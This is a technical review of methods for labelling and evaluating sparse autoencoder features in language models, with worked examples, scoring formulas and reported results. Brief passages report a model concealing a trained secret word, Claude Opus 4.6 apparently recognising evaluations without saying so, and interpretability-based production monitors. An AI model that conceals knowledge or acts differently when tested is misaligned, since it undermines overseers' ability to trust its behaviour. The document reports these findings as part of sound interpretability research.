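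Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is an attempt to reproduce the labelling method Anthropic used for its circuit graphs. It produces very short labels, such as "bleed" and "Time words". For feature 1 in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The passage displayed with both labels is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so both labels fit, but they would lead to very different predictions about other text. One label by OpenAI's o3 includes some of the model's working: "TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions".

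*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) used the most detailed of the four prompts to label features of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model in which each layer contains 128 small networks called experts and uses only eight per token. GPT-5.5 was the explainer. The strongest contexts were often so alike that the explainer described their surface wording. To counter this, the researchers added five contexts drawn at random from the feature's remaining activations, each cut to a 64-token window like the strongest ones.

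The explainer treats the layer number as weak evidence of what a feature does. Early features tend to respond to particular words, middle features tend to respond to abstract patterns, and late features tend to influence the next token. The instructions allow other evidence to override the layer number. A feature whose effect is clearest in the output gets a label such as "Say however". Labels should be two to six words long and specific, such as "European capitals" rather than "locations". The explainer also rates its confidence as high, medium or low, and may answer "Uninterpretable" so that it doesn't have to invent a label for a feature with no describable pattern.

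More evidence does not always give better labels. Paulo and colleagues found that listing activation values raised the median score on one test, fuzzing, only from 0.75 to 0.76, and that asking the explainer to reason step by step brought no significant gain. EleutherAI had found that extra information could lead the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the score slightly more, from 0.73 to 0.76, but using 60 gave no further improvement.

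Some features hardly need an explainer. EleutherAI looked for features with at most 20 distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then placed each token in a sentence with 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature still fired. If a feature still fires, context hardly matters and a list of its tokens is a sufficient label.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

To score a label, researchers usually give it to a second language model, the scorer, and test whether it helps the scorer predict the feature's behaviour on text the explainer did not see. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a good score should penalise both the label "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, and the label "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow.

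**Simulation.** The scorer reads the label and predicts an activation $s_t$ for every token $t$. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2\,\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are the means. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0. Suppose a text of ten tokens contains "stop" twice, and the feature fires at 8 on the first and not on the second. With the broad label, the scorer predicts 8 for both. The correlation is still 0.67, although half of the predicted activations are wrong. If the test uses only texts in which "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", it is 1.

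**Detection.** The scorer reads whole texts and decides for each one whether the feature fires somewhere in it. The score is the share of correct decisions. If the test has unequal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, balanced accuracy is better:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{other texts rejected}}{\text{all other texts}}\right).$$

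EleutherAI used 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random texts on which the feature did not fire. If 30 of the activating texts contained "don't stop" and the other 20 contained "won't stop", the label's score would depend on the 20 random texts.

| Label | Random texts without "stop" | Texts with "stop" in other settings |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
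| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The broad label gets a perfect score on the usual random texts because few of them contain the word. On harder texts, it scores below the narrower label. EleutherAI proposed finding harder texts among those that activate features with similar decoder vectors, since such features often respond to closely related things.

**Fuzzing.** The scorer receives texts with certain tokens marked by delimiters and decides whether the marks fit the label. The score is again the share of correct decisions. EleutherAI drew seven activating texts from each tenth of the range. It marked the right tokens in five and wrong tokens in the other two, matching the typical number of right ones. Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right tokens, and not just the right kind of text as in detection.

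**Purity.** This score concerns how far a feature's strong activations belong to the labelled concept alone. A judge, either a person or a model, marks which texts in a sample contain the concept, without seeing the activations. The texts then go in order from the highest activation to the lowest. Average precision, a standard measure from search engines, is one way to turn this order into a number:

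$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac1R\sum_{k} y_k P_k.$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if the $k$-th text contains the concept and 0 otherwise, $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ texts that contain it, and $R$ is the number of texts in the sample that contain it. If the first, second and fourth of four texts contain the concept, the score is $(1+1+0.75)/3 = 0.92$. The score falls when the feature has a second meaning that also produces strong activations.

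Simulation, detection and fuzzing can give the same label very different scores. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature for web addresses with query parameters whose label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it is easy to recognise a marked address but hard to predict which part of it activates the feature. Another feature, labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. The label identified the right words, but nearly any sentence contains such a verb, so the label didn't help detect which sentences activate the feature.

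Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described particular texts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing is therefore the best single choice, although using it with detection exposes more errors.

Scoring labels costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels for a million features would cost $200. At their rates for Llama 3.1 70B, detection with 100 texts per feature would cost about $5,900 for the same million features, fuzzing $6,800 and the cheaper form of simulation $36,000.

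Few of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons scored well, and OpenAI reported that people wrote better ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to the same explanations, checking whether each neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. It found high error rates even among the explanations with the highest confidence. Sparse features and newer explainers have narrowed the gap between model-written and human-written labels. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, labels by Llama 3.1 70B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for a person's labels, but the person's labels scored higher on simulation, 0.36 to 0.29.

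### Strongest examples or the whole range

The choice of examples changes what the explainer writes. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 examples per feature, chosen in three ways. They then tested the labels on 100 activating texts, spread evenly over the activation range, and 100 non-activating texts. The table gives median scores for more than 500 features. For the embedding score, a small model converts the label and the texts into vectors. The score is the probability that an activating text's vector is closer to the label's vector than a non-activating text's vector is.

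| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels written from the strongest examples did worse on fuzzing and detection but best on embedding. They were also better at rejecting non-activating texts, but their accuracy fell faster than that of the other labels on weak activations.

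The medians are close together, but individual features can differ a great deal. Paulo and colleagues give one example in each direction.

| Feature | Examples | Label, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest | Something that separates, shields or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
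| Food | Strongest | Food, or events that involve food | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The strongest examples of the first feature suggested an abstract concept, but the weaker ones showed that the feature also fires on words with a similar spelling, including the name of a television character. For the food feature, the weaker examples obscured a clear pattern, and the resulting label was hardly better than a random one.

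Labels written from examples across the whole activation range score better partly because the test texts also cover that range. EleutherAI, which obtained a similar result with GPT-2, points out that matching the examples to the test texts should raise the score. A test on only the strongest texts would have hidden the weakness of labels written from the strongest examples. Examples from the whole range are therefore better for predicting where a feature will fire, while the strongest may be better for finding its central concept.

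A mixture like Zhuo and colleagues' is a sensible compromise, and it gives the explainer a chance to detect a mismatch between the two groups of examples.

### Agents that test and revise labels

An explainer that reads examples once cannot do what Templeton and colleagues did with the code-error feature, which was to write new programs and see whether the feature fired. OpenAI had already found in 2023 that explanations improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its text after seeing the neuron's activations on them. FeatureExplainer, the companion to the FeatureFinder search of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, makes this a repeated procedure:

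1. Start with one or more candidate labels.
2. For each label, write 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not.
3. Run the model on them and record the activations.
4. Score each label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the difference between the two groups of prompts.
5. Average the label's ranks on these measures, find where the leading labels are weakest, and write revisions.

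The matched prompts are the main improvement because they supply the hard negative examples that random texts lack. For feature 9004 in layer 0 of a Gemma 2 model, the first label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and did not mention French. After revision, the leading label was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts".

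The procedure can also end without a single best label. For feature 12773 in layer 4, the labels "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" had almost the same average rank (2.3 and 2.6), so the system flagged the feature as having several meanings.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each feature's initial label with revisions from up to four rounds. A revised label ranked first for 64% of 1,600 features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because if all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time. That baseline would be lower if the revisions resembled one another, falling to 50% if all four were identical. The measures used to rank the labels also guide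 the revisions. Comparing the first label directly with the final one on new prompts would show more clearly how much the revisions help. The French example is convincing because it corrects a specific error that anyone can check.

### Models that describe activations directly

Another approach dispenses with example texts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about vectors taken from inside a model. The question contains a placeholder token, as in "Layer 18: ? Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the activity $\mathbf{h}$ at the placeholder:

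$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + |\mathbf{h}|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|}.$$

The added term always has the same length as $\mathbf{h}$, so only the direction of $\mathbf{v}$ matters. A feature's decoder vector can serve as $\mathbf{v}$, so the oracle can in principle describe it without a search corpus.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a given activation. They worked well on some difficult tests. With models trained to hide a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

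Adding sparse features to the training data helped much less. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,000 features at three layers of Qwen3-8B and automatically labeled the first 20,000 features in each. They kept the roughly 45,000 labels with a detection score above 80% and turned each into four yes-or-no questions. For a feature about sports stadiums, the questions might include whether it is related to sports and whether it is related to libraries. In a separate task, the oracle had to write a feature's five top-activating sequences from its vector alone.

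The oracle's accuracy rose modestly on some classification tasks, but hardly changed or fell slightly on the tests for hidden knowledge and behaviour. It became much better at describing its own features, though it did not surpass the baseline, in which GPT-5 mini labelled features by reading examples. The researchers left this data out of the final version, partly because the labels had cost about $1,000 to produce.

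In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for labels in training. Their system resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a written description in place of the list of features. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction accurate.

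This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the descriptions need separate checks. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it, and the researchers found support for this with independent methods. Each description covers everything in one activation on one occasion, so it doesn't provide the reusable name for a single feature, such as feature 31,164,353, that a circuit graph or a steering experiment needs.

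Anthropic now puts more weight on translating a model's internal activity into text than on making a complete inventory of the model's parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had moved towards safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. The team finds this kind of translation tractable. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

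## Do the strongest examples show everything a feature responds to?

A label written from a feature's strongest examples can be wrong in two ways. The feature may fire on text that does not fit the label (a failure of specificity), or it may not fire on text that does (a failure of sensitivity). The strongest examples are a poor guide to either failure because they exclude both weaker activations and text where the feature does not fire.

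Suppose that a feature labelled "bridges" fires on 100,000 tokens of a search corpus, at strengths up to 40.

| Activation | Tokens | Share about bridges | Tokens about bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| 20–30 | 1,700 | 95% | 1,615 |
| 10–20 | 8,000 | 70% | 5,600 |
| 0–10 | 90,000 | 30% | 27,000 |

The 20 strongest examples make up 0.02% of these activations. All 20 are about bridges, but only 35% of all the activations are. If 50,000 tokens in the corpus refer to bridges, the feature fires on 34,515 of them, so its sensitivity is 69%. Even a complete list of its activations would leave out the other 15,485.

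Ignoring weak activations improves specificity but reduces sensitivity. Activations above a threshold of 20 are about bridges 96% of the time, but they cover only 4% of the references to bridges.

### What weak activations contain

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They drew about 1,000 activations of each feature from the dictionary's training data, and Claude 3 Opus rated how well the label fitted each one:

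- **0:** the label is irrelevant to the whole passage
- **1:** it is only vaguely related, or related to a part far from the highlighted text
- **2:** it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby
- **3:** it cleanly describes the highlighted text

The strong activations all fitted their labels well, but the ratings fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The researchers had picked features with simple meanings so that the model could judge them reliably. A typical feature may therefore be less specific.

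Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. In either case the label is roughly right, and weak activations are doubtful or marginal cases of the concept. Some weak activations may instead be errors, either because the dictionary failed to separate two features cleanly or because overlapping directions interfere with each other. Finally, the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

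The test used to check a feature can also be wrong. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined a feature that fires where "board" should come next because the text is repeating an earlier phrase. A simple automatic test classed many of the feature's weaker activations as false positives, but when the researchers read those of medium strength, they found inexact repetitions that the test had missed. They also note that the dictionary had only about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A concept without its own feature might therefore appear as weak activations of several others.

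Sometimes a feature's weak activations clearly don't fit the pattern of the strong ones. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature of SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature fires inside the documentation of Python code, but in the lowest 30% it fires in many other kinds of text.

The researchers tried to remove this problem by training dictionaries whose features could only be 0 or 1. The average feature became easier to label, but more features had no recognisable meaning and fired extremely often, in one case on over half of all tokens. When they weighted each feature by how often it fired, the ordinary dictionaries scored slightly better. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary dictionary scored better even with weighting, so the result may depend on the model.

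Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information normally held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. If so, weak activations carry information needed to reconstruct the model's activity. However, Templeton and colleagues observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity with little increase in reconstruction error. Both can be true if only the very weakest activations are dispensable.

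### Do the largest activations matter most?

Templeton and colleagues argue that low specificity at weak activations is not a great concern, because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. This is plausible for individual activations, since a feature at 40 adds ten times as much to the reconstruction as the same feature at 4. But there can be so many weak activations that they have more impact in total. If we treat each activation as being at the middle of its band in the table above, and assume that impact is proportional to activation, the top band accounts for 1.7% of the feature's total impact and the bottom band for 72%. If impact instead grows with the square of the activation, the shares are 6.7% and 41%.

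In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured these shares in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image in a validation set.

| Images, from strongest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
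| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 15 had nearly nine times the average effect, so strong activations matter more individually. But an explanation based on those 15 images would cover about a four-hundredth of the neuron's total effect. A sparse feature's effect is probably concentrated in fewer inputs, because setting the feature to zero changes nothing on inputs where it was already zero.

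Weak activations of sparse features also seem to affect the output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested features of Gemma 2 2B that respond to a single token. Ablating them damaged the model's output scores more than ablating random features that were equally active at the same positions. The difference was clearest for strong activations but still present in the weakest quarter.

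The argument therefore supports trusting a label when the feature is close to its maximum, but not applying the label to every activation. An alarm that goes off whenever the feature is above zero, or a count of the documents in which the feature fires, would depend mostly on weak activations.

### How often features fail to fire

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because doing so requires an unbiased sample of texts that fit the label. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation in every case.

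Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works for thousands of features:

1. Search two million tokens of text and collect 15 short excerpts that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random sample that favours higher activations.
2. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1 mini and ask for ten new texts that share their common properties and vary in the same ways.
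3. Run the model on the new texts. The sensitivity score is the share on which the feature fires.

The prompt doesn't include a label. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general. Leaving the label out also helps to distinguish problems with the label from problems with the feature. For example, if a feature for watermelons is labeled "fruit", a text about apples will not activate it because the label is too general, but if a new sentence about watermelons doesn't activate it either, the problem is with the feature.

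Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They dropped features that had too few examples or often stopped firing when their examples were shortened, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity, but the scores ranged from 0 to 1. Of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth.

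Chance can't explain these results. If the texts were independent, a feature that fires on 90% of suitable texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten in about one of every 600 tests, or about two of 1,347 such features. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was 0.24, so a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature fires reliably.

The new texts might have failed to activate the features because they were poor imitations, so people compared some of them with the original excerpts without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of 62 failed texts as indistinguishable from a feature's examples, compared to 83% of real activating excerpts.

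Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Features in the largest dictionaries therefore failed to fire on about one in seven texts that resembled their own examples. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested. For a given size, dictionaries with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

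These averages exclude many features. The filters removed 51% of those sampled from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% from the largest ones, and the study did not test rare features or those that need a long context. In a separate set of 112 smaller dictionaries, average sensitivity was 0.98 with the filter for shortened examples and 0.83 without it. The 0.98 figure describes only the features that are easiest to test. Shortening the text causes some of the gap, so 0.83 is probably lower than the true figure.

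A label can score well on standard tests despite these gaps. Quirke and colleagues chose a feature whose label, "the verb 'search' or its variants", had perfect scores on both fuzzing and detection. One of the feature's activating passages, a list of book titles, contains the word "Search", but the feature does not fire on that word. The tests used random texts as negative examples, which rarely expose such gaps.

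### Feature absorption

The training objective can produce such gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that a general feature may stop firing on particular cases because a more specific feature fires in its place. They called this effect "feature absorption".

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and the word "short" by a direction $\mathbf{c}$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activity on "short" is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features here, so its sparsity penalty is $1+1=2$. But the "short" feature could instead have the decoder vector

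$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt2}.$$

It alone can then reconstruct the activity, with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", the reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favours this gap in the general feature.

Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect with artificial data. When four features fired independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature, active on 5% of inputs, fired only when another, active on 25%, also fired. The SAE's version of the more common feature then fired only when the rarer one was absent, so it missed a fifth of the inputs where the more common feature was active.

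They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B by asking it for the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activity that best indicates that letter. Feature 6510 in layer 3 seemed to detect words beginning with S, but it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word's first letter correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector points about a fifth as much along the probe's S direction as 6510's does, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

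Ablating feature 1085 reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. Ablating 1085 no longer had a significant effect once its component along the S direction was removed. The model still used the information that "short" begins with S, but the dictionary stored it in feature 1085 instead of the usual feature for S.

Labels from top examples would be misleading for both features. "Starts with S" is too broad for 6510, and "the word 'short'" leaves out part of what 1085 contributes.

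The study found absorption in every dictionary it tested, and more in larger and sparser ones. Its measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the general feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to dominate. The measure also relies on ablation, which stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses a version without ablation, so it also works in later layers.

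Later work has tried to predict when a dictionary will merge related concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider $k$ related concepts that are active together, such as several kinds of fruit. Each consists of a shared direction and an individual part of length $\alpha$. Representing them separately costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active feature. A single shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2k$, so it is cheaper when

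$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active concepts and 0.33 for four. In this case the general feature replaces the specific ones, the reverse of what happened in the "short" example. Zhang and colleagues treat these as different phenomena that researchers have given the same name, so their formula does not predict which words a first-letter feature will miss.

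Changes to training can reduce absorption. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to training objectives that score each input separately, and adds a penalty for representing the same thing with different features on different inputs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of co-occurring words during training, and reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Neither paper claims to eliminate it. Absorption may not explain every gap in sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell as Matryoshka SAEs got larger, even though these SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones to preserve general features.

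### Is the corpus maximum the true maximum?

The strongest examples in a corpus may not even show what activates a feature most. ADAPT, a method from Cardoso and colleagues, instead builds prompts to activate the feature as strongly as possible. It starts with many prompts, adding likely tokens and keeping the versions that activate the feature most. It then replaces tokens one at a time, taking some replacements from the model's predictions and others from a gradient estimate of which tokens would raise the activation. The prompts are about ten tokens long, and each feature takes around 80 seconds on a single GPU.

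Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B and ranked each prompt against the feature's top 15 dataset examples after removing duplicates. Rank 1 means the prompt beat all 15, and rank 16 means it beat none. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG, an earlier method for attacking chat models, on 70% of the features. ADAPT still failed on some features, so a poor rank may only mean the search got stuck. Repeated GCG runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the dataset maximum. A prompt found by search, like a corpus example, therefore gives only a lower bound on the feature's true maximum activation.

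The prompts are rarely normal sentences. For example, a prompt written to activate both a Marvel film feature and a magnet feature contains the phrase "Stark magnet". But three raters, one of them an author of the study, found that prompts with higher activations usually showed the feature's pattern more clearly. This held even for GCG, which does not optimize for fluency. Nearly all the GCG prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any dataset example were understandable.

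A model trained to write activating text can produce more natural examples. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to do this. Eight of its texts per feature were enough to activate 89% of the features held out from training, and to exceed the highest activation in a ten-million-token corpus for 30% of them. Yet an explainer wrote worse descriptions from these texts than from corpus passages, perhaps partly because the generated texts were less diverse.

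### Sampling the whole range and testing new text

A better description needs examples from every activation band and tests on text written after the label. Examples from every band also tend to improve a label's scores. When the bands have equal width, an estimate of overall specificity has to weight each band by its number of activations. In the bridge example, a plain average over the four bands would give 74% instead of the correct 35%. Reporting specificity for each band is more useful, because readers can then see the activation strength above which the label holds.

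Writing new text from a label can quickly show that the label is bad. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of feature 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, which Neuronpedia labels as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A text written from that label, about buttons in an HTML template, did not activate the feature. The paper's own label named the programming language Dart, and a text written from it reached an activation of 135.5, above the recorded dataset maximum of 80.6.

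He et al. obtained this label by training an explainer to prefer labels whose texts activate the feature strongly. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the explainer's labels scored 55 on how well they help a model write activating text, compared with 28 for Neuronpedia's default labels. But training scored each label by the highest activation among its texts, which could favour labels that are too narrow. The Dart label even names a particular source file. Tests of a label should therefore include a wide range of texts that fit it, along with similar texts that do not.

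Because absorption can affect individual words, a test of a "starts with S" feature should use many different words rather than many sentences containing the same few. When the feature fails to fire, ranking the other features active on that token may reveal one that fires in its place. If a feature fires on all of ten independent texts, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. Firing on fifty out of fifty would raise that lower limit to 94%.

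## Would a different text collection suggest a different meaning?

A label based on one text collection may describe the collection as much as the feature. The top-activating sequences are only the best matches among the texts searched, so a different collection will have different ones. Researchers at Google showed how misleading this can be with a neuron that seemed to mean something different in each collection.

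### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google model that turns a sentence into a vector. They took the 768 numbers in its final layer at the marker that opens every sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. For neuron 221, they searched three corpora:

| Corpus | Sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
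| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Describe a historical event and begin with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes out an object |

Any one of these searches would have supported a confident label. To find out how common the problem was, the researchers tested other randomly chosen neurons and random directions, and added a fourth corpus, another sample of Wikipedia. The activation of a sentence vector $\mathbf{x}$ along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is the dot product $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and a neuron is the special case in which $\mathbf{v}$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

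Two people judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether these were top-activating sentences or a random sample.

| Sentences shown | Number | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences fitting the pattern, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
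| Random sample | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore real, but they changed with the corpus. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora.

The most damaging part of this result is that people found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, which are at least components of the model. If they had found patterns for most neurons but few random directions, the patterns would have been evidence that neurons represent concepts. Because they did not, a clear pattern in the top ten is no evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

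### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple linear classifier could identify the corpus of most sentences from their vectors alone, so the corpora occupy different regions of the model's space. The top sentences for a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

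The researchers attribute the fact that there are patterns at all to local coherence, meaning that sentences with similar content have similar vectors. Suppose that questions about songs form a tight cluster at the edge of the Quora region. For any direction that points roughly towards this cluster, the top ten Quora sentences will be song questions, even if the model has no direction for songs. In the region for novels, the same direction may point to a cluster of sentences about people taking things out of their pockets.

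If this is right, the top sentences should resemble each other about as closely as they resemble their nearest neighbours in the corpus. The researchers scored the overlap between these two distributions of similarity. The score averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004).

Some directions have a meaning that holds across corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted common tokens in each group. In a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, compared with about one in 13 million expected by chance if the corpora were independent. Still, fewer than one in ten of the trends in any single corpus held in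 all four.

The third cause is that people see patterns that are not there. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly, including a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Outliers cannot fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted after the researchers removed the 10% of questions furthest from the rest.

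### Does this apply to sparse features?

An unsuitable corpus is somewhat less likely to mislead us about a sparse feature than about a BERT neuron. A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so a search for its top ten sentences always returns ten, even if nothing in the corpus is relevant. A sparse feature is zero on most text, so a search of an unsuitable corpus should return few examples or none.

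*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses sparse features to check predictions about clinical trials, compared SAE features with neurons and random directions. It kept only the strongest activations at each token, so that similar fractions of each were active. It then scored each feature, neuron or direction on passages written to match the name of a different one. Neurons and random directions still had an accuracy of 36% to 66%, because they are active on almost any text. SAE features had an accuracy of 2% to 4%.

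This shows that sparse features are selective, but a selective feature can still seem to mean something different in each corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues give several examples from their 2026 study of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. An explainer model wrote a separate label for each feature from each of four corpora: the Pile, C4 (a cleaned collection of web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code.

| Feature | The Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code |
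|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7223 | Bacterial species | Diseases, viruses and bacteria | Diseases and infections | Computer viruses |
| Pythia 3070 | Products, services or technical processes | Promotional text for businesses | Disclosures or directives | Comments in assembly code |
| Apertus 4081 | Titles and headings | The end of a phrase | Passive constructions with "by" | Assembly code |

The four labels for feature 7223 are compatible. The feature seems to respond to infection in general, and each corpus shows only part of what it responds to. Feature 4081 looks much more like neuron 221.

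The top examples from different corpora may also differ in strength. If a feature reaches an activation of 800 on the Pile but only 120 on Wikipedia, the Wikipedia examples come from the weak end of its range, where features are usually less specific. Comparing the highest activations in each corpus would show this. Weak activations don't fully explain why BERT neurons seemed to have different meanings in different corpora, since the top-ten activation values for the same neuron overlapped in 38% of comparisons between two corpora.

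### Measuring the instability

Van der Ben and colleagues mainly studied how stable the scores of labels are. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one part of the process at a time:

- **Corpus:** the four collections above, with a new label and new scores from each
- **Draw:** five random draws of ten sequences from a feature's top 100 in the Pile
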